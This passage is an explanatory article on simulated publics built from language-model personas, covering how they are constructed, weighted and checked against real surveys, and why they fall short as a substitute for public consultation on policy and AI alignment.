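# Simulated publics made of AI personas: their use in aligning language models and consulting on policy

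## What a simulated public is and what it is proposed for

A simulated public is a set of language-model personas whose combined answers stand in for the views of a population. A persona is a profile of a person that can include age, sex, region, income, outlook and sometimes a whole life story. A researcher gives the profile to a language model and instructs it to answer as that person would. One persona answering a question is a simulated respondent. Survey researchers also call this a synthetic respondent, and they call the whole set a "silicon sample".

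*From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues, 2026), a German study of car policy, turned each of 514 adults who had answered an online survey in the summer of 2025 into a persona with 57 attributes, including income and trust in the government. Simulated respondents that copy a particular real person are called digital twins. Each persona rated, from 1 to 6, its willingness to vote for a party that supports ending the approval of new combustion-engine cars from 2035. The starting answer was the real person's own. The simulation then ran for 16 rounds, each representing a quarter of a year. In every round, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, received the persona, its recent answers and the current level of support in its state and in the country, and answered again.

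One persona was a 65-year-old woman from Rhineland-Palatinate with a low household income. Her simulated answer was 2 for five rounds, then rose to 4, and fell to 3 in the last round. The model's explanation for the drop mentions her distrust of the government and a ban that "could disproportionately affect those with lower incomes". It also mentions that 73.1% of her state supports the policy.

The program calculated that last figure by adding up the simulated answers from the previous round, not by asking people in Rhineland-Palatinate. Once simulated answers are combined into a claim about what the public thinks, the percentage alone doesn't show where it came from. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) recounts how the American news outlet Axios reported in March 2026 that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The number came from Aaru, a New York start-up that polls AI personas,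 but the article didn't say so at first. The German personas' answers drifted far from those of the people they were based on. In the runs without outside events, the answers moved strongly towards 6 under every version of the prompt.

### How a model answers as someone else

The instruction can be much shorter than a list of 57 attributes. An example in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) opens with "You are a 30-39 year-old White man living in the United States". It adds that he went to college, rarely follows politics, and leans somewhat more conservative on climate than most people who share his general politics. It then gives the instruction "Now answer the survey question as this person would", followed by the question and its numbered options. The model returns a number.

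It can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or part of one) given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that after "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, and changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A persona likewise changes the text before the answer, which shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. Researchers then either let the model write and match its words to an option, or read the probabilities of the options directly. Most studies use only closed questions. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 simulation studies and found only 11 with any free-text component.

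Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, gave silicon sampling its name. They worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and argued that such a model contains many biases and not just one, so that the right profile can bring out the attitudes of a particular group. They called the degree to which this succeeds "algorithmic fidelity". An obvious difficulty is that the people who write on the internet are not the electorate. Their remedy was to take the profiles from a survey that does represent the electorate. If V is a vote and B a background, then

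P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The survey supplies P(B), the mix of backgrounds, and the model supplies P(V | B), how people with a given background vote. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether the model gets P(V | B) right.

GPT-3 came close on presidential votes. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. It gave Donald Trump 47.2% in 2020, against 41.2% in the survey. But the profiles included party identification and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote. In 2020 the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time among strong partisans, but only 53% of the time among pure independents, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues claimed only that the simulation was accurate for groups, not individuals, and only in American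 politics.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, examined whose views a model expresses when nobody gives it a persona. They asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared the distribution of answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score measures similarity from 0 to 1, based on how far answers would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores two thirds, and one that always picks the last scores 0. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was.

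They then tried giving the persona as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as a plain instruction to pretend. For each question they kept whichever form worked best, which favors the method. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but none of the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups disappeared. Predicting which of two candidates a known Republican prefers is far easier than reproducing a group's spread of opinion on 500 contentious questions, so this finding is consistent with the voting result.

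The models in both papers are now years old, but the evidence remains mixed. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for Pew that synthetic respondents still tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

### Three senses of pluralism

AI developers have their own reason to want a simulated public. Training a model on human ratings usually fits it to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to make a model serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three meanings of the term, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses them to classify work in the field. Each requires something different from a simulated public.

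A model is *Overton-pluralistic* if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinion that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the car ban, such a model would set out the climate case, the cost to poorer drivers, and any other reasonable answers. To help with this, a simulated public must include personas who express each reasonable position, though one persona in a thousand is enough to add a position to the list. Judging whether the list is complete requires a standard from outside the simulation. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one way to set it is to survey people, group their answers, and then poll people again on which answers are reasonable.

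*Steerable* pluralism means that a model can faithfully take up a given perspective on request. In a simulated public, each persona has to do this, so the simulated pensioner from Rhineland-Palatinate has to answer as pensioners there would. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite stereotypes. Such stereotyping makes the simulated members of a group answer more alike than the real members do, which researchers call flattening.

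The third sense, *distributional* pluralism, is the strictest. It requires a model to give each answer as often as the population does. If 70% of Germans favoured the ban, about 70 personas in 100 would have to favour it too. Somebody has to choose the target population, which is easy for a national poll and hard for a chatbot with users everywhere. The training that developers use to make models helpful and safe also tends to reduce this kind of pluralism. When Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after that training, the trained model's answers were further from the human answers in nearly every case. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical.

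Being able to describe the proportions does not help a model reproduce them, either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper on silicon sampling, reports a model that correctly described a 70/30 split in a single reply but gave the same answer 200 times in a row when it had to draw one answer at a time. The standard procedure for a simulated public treats each reply as one such draw.

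A set of personas may be good enough for listing the arguments about a policy but useless for estimating how many people support it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had Korean personas debate policy questions in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. Most of the personas gave reasons for both sides, but their opinions before the debate differed from national survey results by around 30 percentage points.

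### The three jobs

One proposed use of a simulated public is to score a model's values. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" benchmark, in which each juror rates a model's responses and a formula combines the ratings. It might take the average or count only the least satisfied juror, and the choice of formula affects how much weight a minority's objection gets. Since no group of people can read everything a model writes, a simulated juror can stand in for each real one. Sorensen and colleagues accept that training may need simulated jurors, but would ideally have people validate the evaluation.

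Another proposed use is drafting a constitution, the set of written principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Personas would propose principles, argue over them and vote, in place of a panel of people or the developer's own staff. This requires two kinds of pluralism, a full range of proposals and then a vote with the right proportions.

The remaining use is public consultation, in which an authority asks people for their views before it decides. A simulated public could preview the reaction to a policy or replace the consultation. One such question, in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), is whether a city should require police to wear body cameras. Some governments have started with a more modest use. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* describes how Singapore's public officers test messages on personas before releasing them.

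A company that misjudges its customers because it relied on a simulation bears the loss itself, as Key points out, but when a government misjudges its citizens in this way, the citizens bear the loss.

### What a real consultation supplies

Whether personas can replace a consultation depends on what the consultation was for, and a real one does at least four things. The first is to tell the authority how many people support the car ban, and which people. This function resembles a poll, and most research on simulated publics has tested it.

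It also brings in facts and arguments that the authority did not have. A pensioner might write that the only charging point in her village has been broken since spring. A persona can write the same sentence, but it would be made up. Personas are more promising as a source of arguments than of facts, because many arguments already exist in the text that models learn from. But Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that the approach may fail on anything novel.

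A consultation also gives the people affected by a decision a say in it. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about research and technology design, where taking part gives people some power over the result. The woman behind the German persona gains no such power when a model answers for her, even if it answers correctly.

Finally, a consultation makes the authority answerable to the people who took part. People who have sent in an objection can ask what became of it, complain that nobody read it, and vote accordingly, but personas do not follow up. In *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, Pereira and Xing observe that citizens judge a policy partly by whether they feel consulted. They write from Singapore, where a national exercise called Forward SG involved more than 200,000 people. A simulated public, however accurate, supplies nothing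 by itself on the last two counts.

### Substitution, supplement and the case for simulating

This is why it matters whether a simulated public substitutes for real people or supplements them. A supplement helps prepare or extend people's input, for example by testing the wording of a questionnaire or collecting objections for a citizens' panel to discuss. Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for substitution, three of them commercial products, and judged ten to be in favour, five mixed and one critical.

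The line between supplement and substitution is easy to blur. Argyle and colleagues recommended silicon samples mainly for piloting studies, which is supplement, but they also wrote that researchers can use the models "prior to or in the absence of human data", and using them in the absence of human data is substitution. Pereira and Xing expect organisations to slide from supplement to substitution, holding fewer interviews once they know that a model can imitate the answers. A workable test is whether personas are the only evidence of what the public thinks when a decision is made. If they are, that is substitution, however the project is described.

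There is nonetheless a serious case for simulating a public, starting with the low cost. The first of the three studies by Argyle and colleagues cost $29 in fees for GPT-3, and one proposal in Agnew and colleagues' review put the price of model answers at about a thirtieth of what workers on Amazon's online task market charge. The political scientist James Bisbee, himself uneasy about simulated respondents, told Mother Jones that polling real people gets harder and more expensive every year. Speed was the most common motive in the review, appearing in 14 of the 16 proposals. It matters most for deliberations because, as Jang and colleagues note, the time and money involved limit how often anyone can hold one.

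Simulations can also take the same personas through the same period more than once, which is impossible with a panel of real people. Torkayesh and colleagues took 514 personas through the years 2025 to 2028 several times, with prompts in German and in English, and with and without a series of news events. The reruns also showed a weakness that a single run would have missed. One persona stayed at 6 throughout when the prompt summarised the situation in environmental terms, but fell to 4 when the summary was neutral.

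The last argument is that a simulated public can include people whom surveys and consultations miss. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) list the ways in which surveys miss people, including groups that are hard to reach and people who decline. Even the careful face-to-face survey in Chile that they used as their human benchmark had a response rate of 61.3%. Open consultations are more exposed to this problem because nobody draws a sample. The people who reply have heard about the consultation and have the time, the confidence or a strong enough interest, and they can differ greatly from the people who will live with the decision. A simulated public can include every group in its census proportion, but in Argyle and colleagues' formula this corrects only P(B). People who never reply to consultations may also have left less text for a model to learn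 from, in which case P(V | B) is least reliable for the groups that the simulation was meant to include.

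## Building a simulated public

To build a simulated public, a team has to decide whom it should represent, where the profiles come from, how many to draw from each group, what each profile contains, which model answers what kind of question, and how to combine the answers. Earlier choices limit later ones. For example, if the source of the profiles leaves out a group, weighting the answers cannot add it back.

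### Naming the population

"The German public" could mean everyone who lives in Germany, every adult citizen, or everyone who drives, and these populations may well disagree about the 2035 car ban. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that Batzner and colleagues audited 63 persona studies and found that many did not properly specify the target population.

The team also needs an official count of the population, from a known date. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a ready-made collection of one million fictitious South Koreans with several official counts. They divided the population into 204 cells, each a combination of sex, age group and province, and measured the gap with the total variation distance:

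TVD = ½ Σ |q(c) − p(c)|, summed over all cells c.

Here p(c) is the cell's share in the official count and q(c) is its share in the collection. For any group made up of these cells, the two shares differ by at most the TVD. The TVD between the million personas and the resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. It was only 0.56 points between the same personas and the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The two counts have different dates, and only the register includes Koreans who live abroad.

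At this stage it helps to list the groups that must appear. For the car ban, these might include rural commuters, people on low incomes and car factory workers. The source then needs fields that identify each group.

### Where the profiles come from

Census microdata are anonymised records of individual people, so a profile drawn from them has a combination of attributes that a real person has. Published census tables are easier to get but often list each attribute separately, and drawing age from one table and income from another can produce implausible people. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. According to research cited in *The Personality Trap* (2026), such combinations can also make a model's answers more biased.

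Census data don't cover politics, so many teams, including Argyle and colleagues, base their personas on respondents to an election study instead. The study's records include party and ideology, but they leave out residents who cannot vote because the study samples the electorate.

Ready-made collections save the most work. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes Nemotron-Personas, a collection of about 53 million personas covering seven countries. *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how NVIDIA's software makes them. It draws five personality scores at random, then draws age, education, occupation, marital status and place together from a statistical model fitted to official data. A language model then writes the person's background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, a language model turns all of this into short descriptions, including one of the person's spending habits and one of their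 health.

The description of the American collection, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), lists no field for income, religion or political party. According to the description, the statistical model treats occupation as independent of location once education, age and sex are known. A persona in Detroit is therefore no more likely to build cars than one in Miami with the same education, age and sex. This would be a serious flaw in a simulation of the car ban.

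The richest source for a persona is an interview with a real person. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a tool for teaching students to find consensus, uses recorded interviews with 90 Americans, recruited for a mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads each transcript and predicts how strongly that person would support a policy. For two policies, a $30 minimum wage and priority for domestic job applicants, the predictions matched what people had said before the interview 82% of the time on average. The interviewer had asked about both topics, so the figure doesn't show how well the method works on other policies. Using interviews also lets users click on a persona and hear the real person's recorded reasons.

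Focus-group transcripts can be used in the same way but contain less about each person. In a 90-minute group of eight, each participant speaks for about 11 minutes on average, partly in response to the others.

### Digital twins from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known digital twins in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script by sociologists that moves from the person's life story to current issues, and it added its own follow-up questions. The average transcript had 6,491 words. To question a twin, the program puts the person's whole transcript into the prompt and instructs the model to answer as that person.

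The participants and their twins then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they answered the questions again two weeks later.

The 85% figure is the rate at which twins chose the same answer as their person (68.85%) divided by the rate at which people repeated their own earlier answer (81.25%). Random guessing would match 27% of answers. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology had a ratio of 0.71, which means they matched roughly 58% of answers.

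Dividing a twin's match rate by the rate at which people repeat their own answers allows for the answers people change within two weeks, which a simulation can hardly be expected to predict. But the ratio then also depends on how consistent people are. If they repeated only 71% of their answers, a twin that matched 60% would also score about 0.85.

Neither figure shows whether the totals are right. Suppose 70 of 100 people favour a policy and the model has all 100 of their twins favour it. The model is right about 70% of the individuals, yet it overstates support by 30 points. In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee accuracy for a population.

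The revision reran the simulation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The twins matched 69.4% of answers, hardly more than before, although the set of questions was slightly smaller because the researchers had removed 27 that closely resembled questions in the interview. The researchers also found that the transcript states the answer to about one question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

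The twins were worse at predicting behaviour. In games played for real money, such as one where participants decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger, no version of the prompted simulation predicted their choices more accurately than assuming everyone made the average choice.

Each of the 1,052 participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, about $63,000 in total. A shorter interview might be enough, since in the original version, deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered the ratio only from 0.85 to 0.79. However, the remaining fifth still included topics from the whole two hours, which a real 24-minute interview might not. A government could not simply use these twins, because the participants consented only to academic research. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour.

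### Proportional samples, equal cells and weights

The simplest way to sample personas is in proportion to the population. With 1,000 personas, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets ten. Ten is enough for a national total but too few to describe the group, especially if its members hold several opinions.

The alternative is to draw the same number of personas from every cell and correct the total afterwards by weighting each persona. A persona's weight is its cell's share of the population divided by its cell's share of the sample. In this invented example, a team draws 250 personas from each of four cells and asks whether they support the car ban.

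| Cell | Share of sample | Census share | Weight | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, under 60 | 25% | 45% | 1.8 | 70% |
| City, 60 and over | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 50% |
| Country, under 60 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Country, 60 and over | 25% | 15% | 0.6 | 20% |

Without weights, support is the plain average of the last column, 45%. With weights it is

0.45 × 70 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 = 52.5%.

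The personas gave the same answers in both calculations, but the weights turned a minority into a majority.

Survey researchers call this cell poststratification. It needs at least one persona in every cell, and preferably many. Song and Hong could use it because their million records filled all 204 cells, but a sample of 1,000 would average about five personas per cell, and some cells might be empty. Raking avoids this problem by matching the totals for each attribute separately. It adjusts the weights to fit the totals for sex, then age group, then province, and repeats until all three fit.

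Weights can become very uneven if the source has few people from a group. Only 2.3% of the participants in Park and colleagues' study had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Each of those roughly 24 people would have to count 4.6 times, so a few unusual interviews could determine the opinion of the whole group.

As in Argyle and colleagues' formula, weighting corrects only the mix of people, not wrong answers within a cell. Adding more personas doesn't correct those answers either.

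### Why a missing group stays missing

Now suppose that the four cells contain only citizens, who make up 90% of the adults, and that foreign residents make up the other 10%. The source has no foreign residents, so their weight would be 0.10 divided by zero, which is undefined. If 20% of them favour the ban, true support is 0.9 × 52.5 + 0.1 × 20, or 49.25%, which is less than a majority.

If a simulated public is missing a group, the program that calculates weights won't necessarily show an error, because the official count may leave out the same group. South Korea's resident register, which pollsters there use for weighting, excludes foreign residents. The 2024 census counted 1.93 million of them aged 19 and over, about 4% of the adults living in the country. A simulated public could match the register exactly without including any of them. The Korean personas also start at age 19, although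 people can vote at 18.

Other sources have similar gaps. The interviews in Agora included only people with at least a year of work experience, so a simulated vote on the minimum wage leaves out anyone still looking for a first job.

If the source data leaves out a group, such as foreign residents, a team does better to find a source that includes them or to state in the results that they are absent. Giving their weight to the most similar personas, such as citizens of the same age in the same region, would assume that foreign residents think like those citizens, which the team does not know. The team could also have a language model invent some foreign residents, but without real records it could not tell whether they were realistic.

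### Who invents the missing details

Even people in the source have gaps in their records, which a language model will readily fill. Li and colleagues tested the effect of letting it do so. Their first profiles contained only facts drawn from census data, such as age, sex, race and state. In the next version, a language model chose the person's income, education and occupation from census categories. Another version added political affiliation and leisure interests in the model's own words, and in the last, the model wrote a free-form description of the person.

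They then had the personas vote in the 2024 American presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, both wrote the profiles and cast the votes, the plain census profiles came closest to the real result. The more of a profile the model had invented, the further the vote moved to the left, and the personas with free descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. Simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although the real results were presumably in the model's training data. The bias remained when a different model cast the votes.

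The drift also appeared outside elections. Personas with more invented detail preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper, less green one. Li and colleagues had no human answers to that question, so the result shows only that the added detail changed the personas' answers. But a team simulating the car ban could raise simulated support for it by asking a model to make the personas more lifelike. This may be because longer invented descriptions were more positive in tone. The personas may include few people with debts or long commutes.

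A team building a simulated public should use data for every attribute that matters to its question. If a census record doesn't list a political party, the team can copy the party of a survey respondent with the same age, region and education, choosing at random among several such respondents to preserve variety. In a collection like Nemotron-Personas, it can keep the statistical fields and leave out the descriptions that a language model wrote. It should also have a reason for each attribute it adds, since Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found no clear overall gain from profiles with several attributes.

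### The model and the form of the question

The largest available model isn't always the best choice. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator that runs on a laptop or a single graphics card. On opinion surveys of the kinds used in its training, its answers were 6.1 percentage points from the real distribution, measured by total variation distance (TVD). Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given a few examples in the prompt, were 6.2 and 6.1 points away. But the Claude models did better on new questions, which are more like a consultation about a new policy. They were off by 3.7 and 3.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the small simulator.

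A model that runs on the team's own computer stays the same, so others can repeat the simulation later. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, and a newer one isn't better in every respect. When Park and colleagues gave models only demographic profiles, GPT-4o reproduced the spread of people's answers better than the much newer Claude Opus 5.5.

Whether to ask open or closed questions depends on what the answers are for. Closed questions give percentages that the team can compare with a real survey. Open questions can bring up arguments that weren't among the listed options. They also make a persona easier to check, as Ma and colleagues point out, because a reader can judge the reasons it gives, such as a conservative persona's reasons for doubting climate policy.

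A team can also ask each persona how likely each option is, instead of asking for a single answer. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) does this and combines the resulting distributions for each demographic group. This may avoid a problem where a model can describe a 70/30 split but gives the same answer every time it has to choose.

### Combining the answers: the Plurals system

The weighted sum in the example above gives an estimate of support, preferably shown beside the result for each group. If the aim is to collect objections or improve a proposal, the personas may need to read one another's answers. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software package that handles both cases, using three kinds of parts called agents, structures and moderators.

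An agent is a language model with a task and, if the user wants one, a persona. The program can pick a real respondent from a 2024 pilot survey of the American National Election Studies and turn that person's attributes and political positions into a profile. It is more likely to pick respondents who represent more people, so a large random sample resembles the electorate without further weighting. The user can add instructions about how to play the persona and how to treat other agents' answers, for example by giving more weight to rational arguments than to emotional ones.

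A structure determines which agents see which answers. In an *ensemble*, no agent sees another's answers, as in an ordinary survey. In a *chain*, each agent reads what earlier ones wrote, and in a *debate*, two agents reply to each other. In a *graph*, the user draws the connections, which run in one direction only. In one example, agents review an email about an incident at work. The agents playing a personnel manager, a press officer and a new employee read the comments of an agent playing a woman before writing their own, but she never sees theirs.

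This gives her more influence than any of the others, and Ashkinaze and colleagues consider this extra influence for minority voices an important feature. As a result, census weights no longer match each persona's influence. Only an ensemble gives separate answers that a team can add up as in a poll.

A moderator is another language model that reads the answers and summarises them or picks out the best ideas. Because it relies on judgement instead of arithmetic, it is better suited to listing concerns than to estimating how many people share them.

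Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the package in six case studies, two of which checked that its parts work as intended. Models given personas from the election study gave more varied answers than models simply told to be a liberal or a conservative, in every comparison using Claude Sonnet and 95% of those using GPT-4o. The researchers describe this result as almost true by definition. They also had agents debate 30 ballot measures and told them to favour either rational or emotional arguments. Twenty online workers, each shown ten pairs of texts, correctly matched the texts to the instructions 89% of the time.

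Three experiments tested whether a simulated focus group helps write something that the real audience likes. In one, GPT-4o had to invent a solar-panel product for conservatives. Asked directly, it tended to produce political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. In the Plurals version, ten simulated conservatives listed the features they would want, and a moderator wrote the product description from their answers. Twenty real conservatives each compared 15 pairs of descriptions and chose the Plurals version 88% of the time.

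The other two experiments used Claude Sonnet and real liberals. Three simulated liberal parents criticised a proposal for a charter school, a publicly funded but independently run school, and another agent rewrote it. Twenty liberal parents preferred the rewritten version to an unrevised one in 69% of 300 comparisons. When the same method was used for a homeless shelter in the participants' own neighbourhood, they preferred the rewritten version in 66% of 200 comparisons. In both experiments, only the Plurals text had been criticised and revised, so some of the gain may come from revision itself, and a critic without a persona might have done as well.

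The last case study gave moderators a value, either avoiding environmental harm or avoiding physical harm, and told them to refuse only the requests that conflicted with it. The moderators decided correctly in 91% of 360 trials.

The preference experiments support using personas to improve a draft before real people see it. They don't show that the simulated conservatives express the same opinions as real ones, because none of the six studies compared both groups' answers to the same questions.

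## Checking a simulated public against real people

To find out whether simulated conservatives express the opinions of real ones, a team has to ask both groups the same questions. The real conservatives' answers are the human benchmark, and they should be collected at about the same time from the population being simulated, preferably through a random sample. The questions also need to be new to the simulation. If a persona's profile already contains the answer, or the model saw the published result in training, the test partly measures copying or memory.

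Even a perfect simulation would not match the benchmark exactly, because the people in the benchmark are only a sample of the public. When a public is evenly split on a question, two random samples of 1,000 people differ by 1.8 percentage points on average. A simulation is useless for estimating support if guessing 50% every time would be more accurate.

### Comparisons with national surveys in the United States and South Korea

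Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) compares the answers of Pew's survey panel, made up of randomly selected American adults, with those of their digital twins on nearly 300 questions. The questions came from surveys in January, March and April 2026, each with between 3,398 and 6,700 twins.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes unusually rich profiles. Each profile contained a person's demographic data, party, vote in 2022 and 2024, and 71 answers from a 2025 survey on matters such as trust in other people and cuts to Social Security. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, added a short commentary on each person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questionnaire as each person's twin, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Each twin got the questions in the same order as the real person,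 and in Spanish if that person had answered in Spanish.

Jang and colleagues surveyed 640 personas from NVIDIA's downloadable Korean collection before letting them debate. The sample had four personas for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona had an invented life story but no recorded political opinions. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, such as whether the state should help families through tax breaks or cash. The researchers compared these answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

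### Average error

The usual measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the simulated and the real percentage for each answer. If s(k) is the share of simulated respondents who choose answer k, h(k) is the share of real people who choose it, and the question has K possible answers, then

MAE = (1/K) × Σ |s(k) − h(k)|, summed over all answers k.

Error figures from two studies are hard to compare if their questions had different numbers of answer options. For example, Pew asked whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. People split 23, 37, 28 and 11%, and the twins split 13, 49, 37 and 0%, so the average error is (10 + 12 + 9 + 11) / 4, or 10.5 points. Merging the options into "legal" and "illegal" would cut the error to 2 points, since 60% of people and 62% of twins chose a legal option.

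Across all three surveys, the twins' average error was 12 points, and the error exceeded 15 points on around 28% of the questions. The size of the error was hard to predict from the topic. The twins somewhat overstated how many Americans worry about the cost of healthcare but greatly understated how many worry about the price of electricity. Only 3% of the twins answered that they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of people. Questions with a long history were no easier. Pew Research Center looked separately at more than 120 questions from its earlier surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points.

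Some of the largest errors were on factual questions. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) covers 13 such questions. People answered about half correctly and the twins about 80%, even though the model was instructed that respondents could realistically be ignorant or wrong. When asked about the First Amendment, 98% of twins correctly answered that it guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people. Twins that didn't give the right answer nearly always chose "not sure", so they reproduced almost none of the public's mistaken beliefs. A government could not use them to find out what people misunderstand about a policy. On opinion questions, people chose "not sure" 16% of the time and twins 4%.

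The Korean personas did much worse. With no persona, the model's answers were on average 41 points from the survey results. Telling it that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With the full life stories, the gap was 31 points. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, 100% of the fully described personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of people. Only 11% of these personas preferred tax breaks to cash, compared with 56% of people.

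On each of the eight questions, between 51% and 70% of people had chosen the first position, so guessing 50% every time would have given an average error of about 9 points. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested did worse, with average errors of 23 to 31 points. These questions favour the 50% guess, because people were fairly evenly divided on most of them.

### Error within groups

To measure the error for a group g, such as Republicans, a team applies the same formula to the answers of that group alone:

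MAE(g) = (1/K) × Σ |s(k, g) − h(k, g)|, summed over all answers k.

President Trump's approval rating shows why a simulated public needs to be checked against real people. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Approve of Trump | People, January 2026 | Twins, January | People, April 2026 | Twins, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
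| Democrats | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Republicans | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |

In April, the gap between the twins and real people was 3 points for Democrats and 19 for Republicans. The twins' overall approval figure stayed at 46%, while the real figure fell from 37% to 34%. Pew had last measured approval as high as 46% in early 2025, at the start of Trump's second term. The decline since then was mainly among Republicans, and the twins didn't reproduce it.

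Across all three surveys, the average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats. It was 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 13.5 for Asian adults and 12.5 for white adults. Chance affects the figures for smaller groups more, but even in a random sample of 500 people it shifts a percentage by only about 2 points on average.

Each of these errors is larger than the error for the whole population, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. Pew asked whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its war with Iran. The twins overstated agreement by 29 points among Republicans and understated it by 9 among Democrats, which left an error of 10 points for all adults. The survey company Verasight saw the same pattern in its own tests. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that an earlier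 simulation came within four points on common political questions, but only because many subgroup errors offset one another.

The errors often followed stereotypes. In the twins' answers, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% in the real people's answers, and 86% of Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45%. Adding demographic attributes can also make simulated answers less accurate for small groups. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two small open models the profiles of American respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Accuracy hardly changed on most of the 31 questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. Such errors are a moral problem as well as a statistical one if those groups have little other say in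 a decision.

### The direction of group differences

An official who wants to know whether older people will object more than younger ones may not need exact percentages. The simulation only has to put the groups in the right order. To check this, a team takes pairs of groups and counts how often the simulated difference points the same way as the real one:

Direction score = pairs in the right order / all pairs compared.

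In one of the Korean questions, support for stronger penalties for environmental offences was 53% among people aged 60 and over and 49% among those aged 19 to 29. Among the personas, support was lower in the older group, at 32% compared with 39%, so this pair counts as wrong.

The personas in Jang and colleagues' study were no help in predicting which groups would be more in favour. They got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties, while random ordering would get about half right. Many of the differences between real groups were small enough to be chance, but the personas did no better when these were left out. Where real groups differed by more than 5 points, the personas got 14 of 39 comparisons right and reversed 19. None of the six models got more than 51 of the 110 right.

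Pew's twins had each person's party and voting record, and on the partisan questions above they put Democrats and Republicans in the right order. But Smith notes in Pew's results that they often exaggerated the gap between the parties. On civilian casualties, the real gap was 46 points and the simulated gap was 84. A score that checks only the direction of the gap would count that result as correct, so it can't replace measuring the error within each group.

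### Spread within a group

Even if each group's most common answer is right, the simulation may still flatten the group. One way to measure this is the probability that two randomly chosen members give the same answer. If p(k) is the share of the group that chooses answer k, then

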